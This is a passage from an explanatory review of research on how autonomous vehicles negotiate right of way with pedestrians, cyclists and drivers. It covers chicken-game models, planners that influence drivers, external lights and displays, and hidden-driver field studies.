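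Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test with a real AV, a small one-person vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. To slow the pedestrians down as well, the researchers told them to put a foot on every floor tile. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to arrive together, the software played Sequential Chicken every half second to choose between full and half speed. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any time by letting go of a switch.

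Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings, producing 572 recorded moments of conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. People rarely yielded at four metres but had almost always yielded by the time they were close, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, nearly everyone still in conflict yielded, whereas the model predicts only about half would.

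In the best fit, a crash was again only as bad as losing three seconds. Nobody would consider a real collision so minor, so the figure probably reflects the slow vehicle, the passenger with the switch, or discomfort at being so close. The study shows that the model can describe how people behave around a slow vehicle. It doesn't show that an occasional refusal to yield makes people give way more often, because it had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields.

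### Planning for another driver's response

Traditional AV software predicts where other drivers will go and stays out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes AVs defensive and hard to read. Their planner instead predicts how a driver will respond to each thing the AV could do, and chooses the action with the best overall result for the AV:

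chosen action = the a that maximises R(a, h(a))

Here R is the AV's reward and h(a) is the driver's best response to action a. To predict that response, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's apparent goals from their behaviour.

The planner found several ways to change drivers' behavior. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. The researchers had not programmed any of these movements as signals. Backing up resembles the exaggerated motion of Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arms, because a car that meant to go first would have no reason to back up.

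Sadigh and colleagues ran a user study in which people drove the other car, and the planner seemed able to change their driving as intended. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, describes the planning problem as a leader-follower game in which the AV commits to an action and the driver chooses the best response. Going first gives the AV an advantage it may not have on the road. In a game of chicken, whoever commits first wins, and a driver who expects the AV to brake may try to commit first too.

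Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, point out that it is often unclear who should lead. In their model, the AV and the other drivers each choose the best response to everyone else's plans. The drivers also differ in how much they care about other people, which psychologists call social value orientation. The model expresses it as an angle, φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

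A driver at 0° is egoistic and considers only their own reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally, and a driver at 90° is altruistic and considers only the other's reward. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

Suppose an AV is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Braking would delay the oncoming driver by 2 units of time, and not braking would delay the AV by 5. An egoistic driver values keeping going at 0 and braking at −2, so they keep going. A prosocial driver values keeping going at −3.5 and braking at −1.4, so they brake. Drivers switch to braking when their social value orientation angle exceeds about 22°. An AV that can estimate this angle from how the driver approaches can therefore predict whether it will be able to turn.

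Schwarting and colleagues tested these predictions on recordings of 92 merges on a Californian highway. Their baseline was a model that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, the squared error in predicted position was 5% lower when their model assumed that everyone was egoistic, 18% lower with the best fixed angle for each encounter, and 25% lower when the angle could change over time. Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than those already in the lane.

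The changing angle is hard to interpret as a personality trait. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic at first, became more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and turned egoistic again once the other car had merged. The estimate may mostly track what the driver has just begun to do. That can still improve predictions, but it gives the AV less warning than knowing the driver's character would. The researchers tested the AV's own driving only in simulation, where the other cars followed the same kind of model.

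### An AV that adapts to how people yield

Yang and colleagues asked whether drivers prefer an AV that responds to them over one that follows an order fixed in advance. They trained a neural network on recordings of pairs of human drivers meeting at junctions in a simulator. As their adaptive AV approached a junction, the network determined whether it should cross. If not, the car kept slowing and reran the network until conditions became favourable.

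The researchers compared this AV with two others. All three first matched the participant's speed so that both cars would arrive at the junction together. The "never-yield" AV then drove through whatever the participant did. The "always-yield" AV slowed down, crept to the edge of the junction at a constant low speed, and then accelerated across.

Fifty drivers from New York City met each AV at four kinds of junction in virtual reality. The junctions had no traffic lights, and both roads had yield signs. After each encounter, the drivers rated how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt, each on a five-point scale, and how closely the other car's behaviour resembled real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 10. The analysis covered the 544 of 600 encounters in which the driver had noticed the other car.

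| | Adaptive AV compared with always-yield | Adaptive AV compared with never-yield |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.97 higher | 0.86 higher |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | No clear difference |

The never-yield AV was easy to read but unpleasant to encounter. One participant said its firmness made it easy to know who should yield, but 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. Legible motion can still be stressful if people think the car is going out of turn.

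The always-yield AV made people more hesitant than either of the others. It crept forward and never stopped, and several participants could not tell whether it was waiting for them or about to cross. One called it "pushy aggressive" because it reminded them of drivers who inch forward to hurry others along. The result is therefore better evidence against creeping than against yielding, and only weak evidence against the idea that drivers will exploit a car that yields.

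Formal priority had little effect on how people felt overall. When asked how they decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 people mentioned who arrives first, and only four mentioned the rule that the driver on the left gives way when two drivers arrive together. An AV that followed the written rule exactly would often surprise such drivers.

The experiment relied on people's reports of how they felt. Yang and colleagues also recorded the vehicles' movements but left most of the analysis of them for later, so these results don't show whether the adaptive AV saved time or let people through more often. They expect the adaptive AV to do less well in places with different driving habits. A fairer comparison would have been with an AV that braked early and stopped clearly, as the previous section's planners would make it do.

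### Do people exploit cautious cars?

There is some evidence that people take advantage of cautious AVs. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire by Deb and colleagues and a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues, which both suggest that pedestrians may push in front once they understand that an AV will stop. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the passenger had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

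Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video of a September 2026 incident in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab stopped, and he ran alongside it and tried again. A Jeep driver stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes.

Millard-Ball's model is about people who exploit automated cars by stepping out to save time, whereas this man spent time provoking a reaction. More assertive driving would be a poor remedy for this kind of obstruction, because a car has to brake for anyone who jumps out, whatever their reasons. The video shows that people can easily obstruct robotaxis, but not how often they do. Ordinary robotaxi encounters at crosswalks provide better evidence of that.

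People who seem to exploit AVs may sometimes only be using a right they already have. If pedestrians now yield at crossings where the law gives them priority, it is because they fear drivers. An AV that stops reliably would remove that fear. Its passengers would lose time, but it would be odd to call this unfair to them. The complaint of unfairness is stronger where pedestrians have no priority, or where a steady stream of them holds up a bus full of people.

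### Assertive driving and intimidation

Some researchers think assertive driving can improve safety as well as save time. The overview of the leader-follower work calls the resulting manoeuvres "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving AVs in California, in which human drivers had rear-ended the AV in 57% of cases. They attribute many of these crashes to unexpected behaviour by the AV, but the percentage alone cannot show that more assertive driving would have prevented them.

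Other drivers may also respond to assertiveness by keeping away. In a simulator study by Pan and Shi that Lee and Domeyer summarise, drivers followed aggressive AVs at longer distances and drove closer to the edge of the road. Subtler pressure may have no effect. In a simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, brief decelerations meant as "nudges" did not change which gaps drivers accepted when overtaking.

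Any visible motion may influence others, so influence alone is not wrong. A car that brakes early influences a pedestrian by giving her true information about what it will do. It would manipulate her if it relied on a false impression, for example by speeding up towards a crossing where it was always going to stop. It would intimidate her if it relied on her fear of a harm it could easily avoid.

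Blocking a driver is harder to judge. In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an AV first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second (83 km/h), the AV slows down to block the driver until they change lanes. It times the slowdown to steer them into the widest gap in the next lane, which could make the change safer. But the driver sees only a slow car, with no sign that it is trying to move them. They have not agreed to the manoeuvre and might object if they knew its purpose.

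One response is to make the planner consider how much its actions inconvenience others. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) added courtesy to the planner's aims and found that courtesy also helped explain human driving in recorded traffic. A courteous planner could still block someone if the benefit to its passengers were large enough, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give other people's interests.

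The danger to a pedestrian depends on who can still prevent a collision. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone" in which the car can still stop but the pedestrian cannot get out of its way. A car travelling at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 6.6 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.3 seconds to cross the width of the car, during which the car covers 10.7 metres. If she is in its path when it is between 6.6 and 10.7 metres away, her safety depends entirely on the car, so a threat from it would be most frightening and hardest to justify at that distance.

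Camara and Fox note that if designers deliberately programmed a car to hit someone occasionally, a court might treat a death as premeditated. They consider it unclear how the law would treat smaller harms, such as deliberately making a pedestrian uncomfortable. The UK Law Commission has considered their model in its work on automated vehicles.

A threat that the car never carries out avoids the injuries, but it works only until people learn that the car always stops. The car can still be assertive in a more modest way, by showing early that it is going first, while the pedestrian is still safely on the kerb, and braking if she steps out anyway. A determined person could still stop the car every time, but street design and the police should prevent that, rather than the way the car moves.

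## Lights, displays and sounds added to motion

Switching on a light takes a car almost no time or energy, unlike braking early, and the car can do it before it brakes. But a car that is going to drive on can show the same light just as easily, through a fault or a mistake. A pedestrian therefore has reason to rely on the light only if cars showing it have usually stopped.

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on eHMIs from 2014 to 2025. Lights were the most common design, followed by screens. Others included animated eyes, images projected onto the road, sounds, and devices for pedestrians to wear. The reviews among these publications largely agree that an eHMI should show in simple terms what the vehicle is doing or about to do, and should not tell people what to do. They still disagree about whether AVs need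 one.

### Whether the missing driver leaves a gap

Supporters of eHMIs argue that a driverless car needs a substitute for a driver's glance, nod or wave. Opponents reply that drivers rarely signal in these ways and that pedestrians often cannot see it when they do. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, set out the arguments on both sides without deciding between them.

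A 2019 study by Moore and colleagues supports the opponents. De Winter and Dodou report that pedestrians in the study usually crossed without noticing an AV's unusual features, and hardly changed how they walked even when the driver's seat was empty. Tran and colleagues also cite early trials in which a hidden person drove the car and pedestrians read its movement much as usual. These trials show that people can manage without seeing a driver if the car moves as it would with a human driving. They are weaker evidence about software-driven cars that creep or hesitate where a human driver would not.

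Eye contact seems to matter for part of an encounter. De Winter and Dodou describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues in which people held down a key while they felt safe to cross. The driver's gaze made no difference while the car was far away, and people did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if its driver was looking at them. When the car was slowing or waiting, however, eye contact made them more willing to cross. The loss of a driver's eye contact therefore appears to matter only when the car is slow enough not to be an obvious threat and the pedestrian still doubts that it will stop.

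A better argument for eHMIs is that a display could show a pedestrian whether the car has detected her, which she cannot judge while it holds its speed. In a virtual-reality study by Epke and colleagues, summarised by de Winter and Dodou, people gestured at an approaching AV, and some versions of the car responded by displaying "I SEE YOU". The message let people stop gesturing sooner. This argument doesn't depend on how often drivers wave, though a pedestrian could easily mistake "I see you" for a promise to stop.

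Supporters also point out that movement can mislead people. De Winter and Dodou cite Habibovic and Davidsson's analysis of 56 crashes at European junctions involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them too. An early signal might have prevented some of these crashes, but so might a car that reliably detects people and brakes for them.

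The claim that movement already tells people enough rests mostly on studies of adults, and children may need more help. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) found that, without an eHMI, children relied too heavily on gradual slowing to judge whether an AV was yielding.

Most people say they want eHMIs when researchers ask them, but this is weaker evidence that eHMIs help than it seems. De Winter and Dodou describe a field study in which Forke and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had met an automated shuttle with a display. Seventeen called external communication necessary and eight called it helpful, yet only 16 said that this display made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. On a busy street where Cefkin and colleagues tested a light strip, pedestrians often did not notice it, but most told interviewers afterwards that they liked the idea.

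The test setting also affects whether eHMIs appear to help. A review by Rouchitsas and Alm, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that virtual reality studies tend to give clear results in favour of eHMIs, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give mixed results. A virtual street usually has one car and little else to look at, so a light on that car is hard to miss.

### What a light adds to braking

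A light can show what a vehicle will do before its movement does. In an experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou reproduce, 28 people in virtual reality held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The cars that stopped always began to brake 35 metres away, and their displays changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres to show that they would yield. All four displays, among them a smile, a moving light strip and the word "WALK", made people feel safe sooner than no display did. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before braking began.

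De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because a human driver has few ways to announce braking in advance. However, for those 15 metres the pedestrian can rely only on the light. If the light is wrong, she cannot tell from the car's movement until the car reaches the point where it should have started braking.

A display can also help when it comes on with the brakes. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a pedestrian icon flashed in the car's grille from the moment the car began to slow. People decided to cross earlier and spent less time looking at the car than when the car had only a label and roof sensors. But a light does not seem to make up for poor driving. In a study with a real vehicle, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues found that people felt safer and trusted the vehicle more when a yielding light accompanied early braking than when it accompanied late braking.

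Most of this research has concerned pedestrians. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues analysed, 424 included pedestrians, 73 drivers and 51 cyclists. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested one signal on all three groups. Forty people took each role in turn in virtual reality, walking across a road, driving with a steering wheel and pedals, and riding a stationary bicycle. The AVs had either no light or a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when they yielded. The researchers did not tell participants what the light meant.

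| | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

People in every role rated the encounters better with the light, but only drivers became faster. The drivers were at a junction where the traffic rules left each of three cars waiting for another, so neither the rules nor the cars' movement settled who should go. The light made no clear difference to pedestrians' timing. Cyclists, who had priority over AVs turning across their path, took longer to enter the junction with the light. In two of the three kinds of scene they also looked at the AVs more when the light was there, so they may have slowed down to watch the light.

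Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this better than the timings do. All the participants were between 21 and 30. Every AV they interacted with yielded to them, so the light was never wrong, and the experiment could not show the dangers of trusting it, only the benefits.

### When the light and the movement disagree

Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics*, tested how people respond when an automated vehicle's light doesn't match its motion. In the study, run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), an automated car or bus approached in virtual reality with no light, a steady light strip that meant only that it was driving itself, or a pulsing strip that meant it would give way (DLR, *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, 2025).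 When the vehicle did give way, people started crossing earliest with the pulsing strip.

In trials where the strip pulsed but the vehicle drove on, participants tended to rely on the vehicle's movement. But Lee and Domeyer report that 3 of the 31 crossed unsafely in these trials, while nobody did when the vehicle drove on with a steady strip or no strip. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants also indicated their crossing with a hand controller instead of walking in front of a vehicle, which may have made them less careful.

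The evidence for over-reliance is stronger when people have had time to get used to a light. In *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) studied what they call misuse, in which a pedestrian steps into the road because she follows the eHMI uncritically. According to de Winter and Dodou, participants crossed a virtual road in front of AVs whose light strips signalled when they would stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip came on but the AV kept its speed. Many participants stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car.

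The game of chicken in the previous section shows how reliable a light would have to be. With the losses assumed there, a pedestrian should go only if she is more than 99.6% sure that the car will wait. Suppose that she thinks stopping and driving on equally likely before she looks at the light, and that every car that stops for her shows it. If a share f of the cars that drive on also show it, then:

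P(car will stop | light is on) = 1 / (1 + f)

This exceeds 99.6% only if f is below about 0.4%, or one car in 250. A light that came on wrongly for one car in 100 would leave her 99% sure, which is less than the 99.6% she needs. She can accept a less reliable light if she checks it against the car's movement, but she may stop checking after the light has been right many times.

Researchers have paid little attention to malfunctions, misleading signals and excessive trust, although such failures could do the most harm. Only 14 of the publications analysed by Tran and colleagues examined any of these.

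### One message, several readers

A light can mislead someone even when it works correctly. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking steadily to stop for a pedestrian 60 metres away, and switches on a light that means "I am stopping". A second pedestrian, waiting only 30 metres away, may think the car is stopping for her, but it will pass her at 35 km/h with the light on.

The car's movement looks different to the two pedestrians. For the one at 60 metres, the car's time to arrival falls by half a second every second, so it will stop just as it reaches her. For the one at 30 metres, it initially falls by three quarters of a second every second, so the car will not stop in time. The movement therefore gives each pedestrian information about her own crossing point. A light doesn't, unless the designer adds that information. Kaleefathullah and colleagues argued that failures like the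 one in their experiment could happen on real streets when an AV is stopping for one pedestrian but has not detected another.

Instructions make the problem worse, because a pedestrian who follows the word "WALK" may step in front of a second vehicle that isn't stopping, or may act on a message meant for someone else. This is why most reviews recommend that an eHMI describe the car and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross.

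However, people understand instructions more easily than abstract lights. De Winter and Dodou cite several experiments in which "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" were among the clearest messages, while people had to learn what the lights meant. "GO" confused people because it could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car was about to. Colours can also be ambiguous. Designers often choose cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades look too much like green.

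Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, tried to settle such issues with a list of 223 questions covering cost, accessibility, visibility and other qualities. They scored four displays and a car that used movement alone, and concluded that the best approach combines deliberately designed movement with well-placed text. This result is partly due to the scoring, which gives credit for using text and for conveying many kinds of information. A designer more worried about distraction might count conveying so many kinds of information as a fault.

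Comparatively few studies have tested displays with several pedestrians or several vehicles. Tran and colleagues found 43 publications that dealt with such situations. Lyu and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which encountering several AVs with different displays made the cars' intentions less clear to people, who then took longer to decide. A display that works well alone may therefore work badly once each manufacturer has its own.

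### When to show a signal

An early signal is usually more useful than a late one, because people need time to act on it. Lee and Domeyer summarise a driving-simulator study in which Gwak and colleagues tested a display on automated trucks that joined a motorway in a platoon, a group driving close together. According to Gao and colleagues (2025), the display showed the area where the truck would merge. When the display appeared at the start of the merge, drivers found the truck harder to avoid and drove more riskily, for instance by changing lanes abruptly. When it appeared 300 metres before the merging lane began, they avoided the truck more easily and no less safely. A truck travelling at 80 km/h takes about 13 seconds to cover that distance.

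For a pedestrian, however, a signal that comes on at a fixed distance may be unnecessary or may distract her from other traffic. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, designed a display that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian do not seem to have agreed who will go first. Their software estimates each side's intention from its distance and speed, using boundaries learned from 275 recorded encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. It then calculates a score for agreement:

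agreement = s_car × (1 − s_ped) + s_ped × (1 − s_car)

Here s_car and s_ped are numbers between 0 and 1. Each is close to 1 when that side looks set to go first and close to 0 when it looks set to wait. If the car's number is 0.05 and the pedestrian's is 0.95, the score is 0.91 and the display stays off. If both are 0.1, each side is waiting for the other, the score drops to 0.18, and the display comes on. It also comes on if both are 0.9, when both are about to go, so it is used only for the two bad outcomes in a game of chicken.

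Thirty-two people tried the display in virtual reality and compared it with no display and with a display that came on whenever the car was within 25 metres. The table gives the averages for a car that stopped.

| | No display | On within 25 m | On when intentions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first look at the car to starting to cross | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Total time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
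| Self-rated attention to surrounding traffic (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The fixed-distance display helped people cross sooner, but they paid less attention to the rest of the traffic. The selective display avoided most of this loss of attention. It still came on in every trial where the car stopped, so its advantage in those trials came from better timing. When the car drove on, the display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. In the other 15, the pedestrians had apparently already understood that they should wait.

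Sun and colleagues have shown that a car can choose when to signal, but the messages in their design were "WALK" and "DON'T WALK". A human-driven car was approaching in the far lane, and on a street like this, a pedestrian told to walk could step in front of another vehicle. Timing can't fix this weakness, but the same method should work with a message that only describes what the car is doing.

### What is on the road and what the rules allow

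Few designs have reached public roads. Tran and colleagues found 29 passenger-car concepts from manufacturers, including projected zebra crossings and headlamps that look like eyes, but only ten deployments. Several of these used little more than ordinary lamps or the horn. In China, the robotaxi companies Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on movement, and there is no public record of either widely deploying an eHMI. Lyu and colleagues do mention one mass-produced Chinese car with an external display, the IM L7.

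Waymo's display is a dome of LEDs on the roof. In 2020 it showed identifiers that helped riders find their car. By 2023 it also had symbols to warn others that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out, and a message to tell cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo has also added sounds, including a melody that helps riders with poor sight find the car, alerts for emergency crews, and legally required reversing beeps.

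Most of these signals give people information that the car's movement could not, and are unrelated to whether it will yield. A driver waiting behind a stopped Waymo car may not be able to see the pedestrian in front of it, and a cyclist cannot tell from a parked car's position that a passenger is about to open the door. Waymo appears to use its display where movement conveys least, whereas many experiments have tested displays on a car that is visibly slowing down.

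Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps, which show that the car is driving itself. The table lists the main rules and guidance as of 2025, according to Tran and colleagues and, for the ISO documents, Lee and Domeyer. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets vehicle regulations that many countries apply. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes guidance that has no legal force of its own.

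| Issued by | Document | What it means for external signals |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | ISO/TR 23049:2018 and ISO/PAS 23735:2025 | Signals should match the vehicle's motion, give no advice, and use three messages at most |
| UNECE | Regulation 149 | Symbols projected onto the road must be white |
| United States | Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 | Restricts the colour, position, brightness and flashing of exterior lamps |
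| China | Draft national standard (2023) | Would set specifications for marker lamps, but was not yet in force |
| Singapore | Rules for AV trials | Provide for distinctive lighting that shows automated mode |

Neither ISO document takes a position on whether AVs need an eHMI. The American lamp standard and UNECE Regulation 149 rule out many designs, such as a coloured zebra crossing projected onto the road, although neither was written for AVs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published a recommended practice for marker lamps. Tran and colleagues found AV-specific legislation covering external signals only in Singapore.

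Regulators and standards bodies are thus moving towards lamps that show whether a person or the automated system is driving, although a pedestrian at the kerb has more need of other information. In the experiment by Lau and colleagues, people started crossing earlier with the pulsing strip, but not with a steady strip that had this meaning. The written label in Lyu and colleagues' study did not make people cross earlier either. DLR reports that the steady strip gave people more confidence in buses but less in small cars.

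Marker lamps may still be useful to others. De Winter and Dodou point out that they could help a police officer see why the person in the driver's seat is on the phone. But the lamps would also make AVs easier to recognise, and so easier to exploit in the way Millard-Ball expects.

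## How pedestrians and cyclists respond to driverless vehicles on real streets

Pedestrians on a real street have other things on their minds and could be hit by the car, whereas participants in a virtual reality study know that the car can't hurt them and that the researchers want them to judge it. To study people on real streets before driverless cars were legal or reliable enough to use there, researchers hid the drivers of ordinary cars.

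### A driver dressed as a car seat

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as an empty car seat and filmed how people on the Stanford campus responded to the car in the winter of 2015. The costume was a frame of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through fabric around the head. The driver wore black gloves and held only the bottom of the steering wheel. To make people notice the car, the researchers put sensors on its roof and front and added stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

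The researchers filmed 49 people at the exit of a car park, where cars cross a pavement and pedestrians have the right of way, and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. A coordinator radioed the driver whenever someone approached the car park exit, so that the car and the pedestrian would arrive together. The team interviewed 30 people, but not the cyclists, who were going too fast to be stopped safely.

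On the first day the driver drove conservatively. On the second he approached faster, stopped later, and then let the car move forward briefly just as the pedestrian was about to cross. This imitated a detection system that works unevenly.

Nearly all of the 67 people walked in front of the car as if nothing were unusual. Only two clearly avoided it by walking around it, both on the second day, and both looked for a driver who could clear up the confusion. Others slowed down or stopped briefly. One person waited to see what the car would do, began to cross, then stopped again because the car "intended to start".

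Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Of the 22 who were asked, 19 said the car had done what they expected. People were also forgiving. The one person who seemed upset by the car's creeping said they would have reacted much worse to a human driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people managed without a driver's acknowledgement because they are used to doing without it, for example at night. They conclude that designers may not need to add a robotic face or special lights for most pedestrians.

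The study had no comparison with a visible driver, so the judgement that people crossed normally when the driver was missing rests on how their paths looked on film, where a half-second delay would have been easy to miss. People on a Silicon Valley campus are also probably more enthusiastic about self-driving cars than most. The second day's finding is more useful: people hesitated when the car's movement stopped making sense. However, the researchers changed the car's speed, its stopping point and the false start together, so the study can't separate their effects.

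### Who notices the empty seat

Later studies hid the driver behind tinted glass or mirror film, or moved the controls to the passenger's side, but disguising the driver as a car seat remained the most common method. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in such studies noticed the missing driver in about 80–90% of encounters.

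That figure probably overstates how often people would notice on an ordinary street, because the cars usually carried conspicuous equipment. Moore and colleagues, who ran one of the studies, thought few people would have noticed without it. People can also answer "no driver" only because the sky's reflection in the windscreen stops them seeing inside. In a study by Hensch and colleagues, 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but when there was a driver, only 52% recognised this.

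Berge and colleagues tested 37 cyclists on a closed path in Delft, using a plain grey Toyota Yaris. The car approached from the left at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres from the path. Each cyclist passed it four times, twice with the driver visible and twice with the driver hidden in a seat costume. The researchers then asked what the cyclists had looked at and whether anything had stood out, without mentioning a driver.

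Eleven of the 37 people (30%) said the driver had been missing. Another 19 mentioned a driver but did not say that the driver was sometimes absent, and seven never mentioned a driver. Some of these people may have noticed the empty seat and not thought it worth reporting, so 30% is best taken as a minimum. However, the car was slow and there was hardly any other traffic, which may have made the empty seat easier to notice.

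The cyclists then rode the route four more times, this time calling out whether they saw a driver. They were right in 127 of 136 passes, or 93%. (Lee and Domeyer's editorial gives 98%, but the paper's own count is lower.) Eye-tracking glasses and video showed how the task changed their riding:

| | Before they were told | When looking for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the car in the last 10 seconds | 27% | 45% |
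| Time spent looking at it from 5 to 10 metres away | 26% | 65% |
| Lowest speed, as a share of highest speed | 86% | 84% |

Cyclists can usually see whether a slow car has a driver, but most of them don't check. Until they were given a reason to check, they divided their attention between the car and the path. When the car was more than 15 metres away, they tended to look at the road in front of it, perhaps to judge where it was going. Once they had a reason to check, they slowed slightly and looked through the windscreen. Berge and colleagues infer that people could turn to a driver's signals when a vehicle's movement is not enough. They also note that cyclists look at vehicles in short glances, so any display has to be readable in a single glance.

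### Whether knowing changes what people do

In *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (2025), Harkin and colleagues had a car turn across the path of pedestrians and cyclists at a junction with traffic lights in Munich. The driver was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, so that the car seemed driverless. The pedestrians and cyclists knew nothing about the experiment.

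Turning cars are harder to read than cars driving straight on. They have to slow down for the bend whether or not they will give way, so slowing is a much weaker sign of what they will do next.

According to Lee and Domeyer's summary of the results, people started crossing sooner in front of the apparently driverless car and turned their heads towards it more often, both while crossing and afterwards. They did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7% correctly identified the car as an AV.

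If only the people who recognised the AV behaved differently, the average would hide most of the effect. For example, if each of them set off a second earlier, the average across everyone would change by less than a fifth of a second. Others may have looked at the car because something seemed odd, without concluding that it was driving itself. People may have started sooner because they trusted the car more, or because they wanted to get out of its way.

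How the car moved also mattered a great deal, according to Harkin and colleagues. Harkin's dissertation, *Interaction at Intersections*, combines the Munich study with two laboratory experiments. It found that people behaved more confidently and felt safer when a turning car braked early and continuously, and became cautious when it moved more abruptly. In the laboratory, telling people the car was automated had less consistent effects, which depended heavily on the situation.

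In many experiments, researchers tell participants at the start that they are about to meet an automated car. Mohammad and colleagues, cited by Lee and Domeyer, observe that these studies tend to find that people treat AVs differently, while studies in which participants aren't told often find no difference. The Delft results suggest one reason. Telling cyclists to look for a driver made them look at the car much longer and ride a little more slowly, whether or not it had a driver. Some of the effects that researchers attribute to automation may therefore come from telling participants about it.

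People's beliefs about a vehicle can also change how they interpret its movements. Berge and colleagues describe an online study by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues in which cyclists who were told that an AV's sensors were reliable felt surer that it had detected them and were more inclined to keep riding. Berge and colleagues also cite a study in which some pedestrians attributed a car's crawling forward to a poor human driver, while others attributed it to advanced automation.

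Whether researchers should tell participants in advance that a car is automated depends on the situation being studied. They shouldn't if they want to know how people respond when a car without obvious sensors first appears in a town. In a city full of robotaxis, however, many pedestrians already know what the equipment on the roof means, so participants who have been told resemble them more than participants who haven't. Researchers who announce the automation can't treat the results as the response of unsuspecting passers-by.

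### Software at the wheel

A hidden driver can copy an AV's behaviour only as far as the researchers understand it. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues used a car that drove itself towards a zebra crossing on a Spanish university campus. A backup driver sat at the controls and a supervisor in the back, and the researchers told participants that neither would intervene unless there was danger.

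The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 metres from its stopping point, at 0.87 m/s², or 20 metres from it, at 1.7 m/s². In half the runs, a light strip on the front bumper glowed red while the car cruised and turned green when it started to brake. Participants knew green meant the car had detected something in its path and was responding. They stood with their backs to the road, turned round on a signal and walked towards the crossing. Before the four test runs, the car drove through once without stopping, so that participants wouldn't assume it always gave way.

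Thirty-two people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would stop for them. The averages below come from the published counts of their answers.

| | No light | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, early braking | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Firmer, later braking | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The light raised people's confidence whether the car braked early or late. When the car braked early, people stepped into its lane while it was farther away, even without the light, and the distance was greater still when the car also showed the light. When the car braked late, people crossed no sooner with the light than without it.

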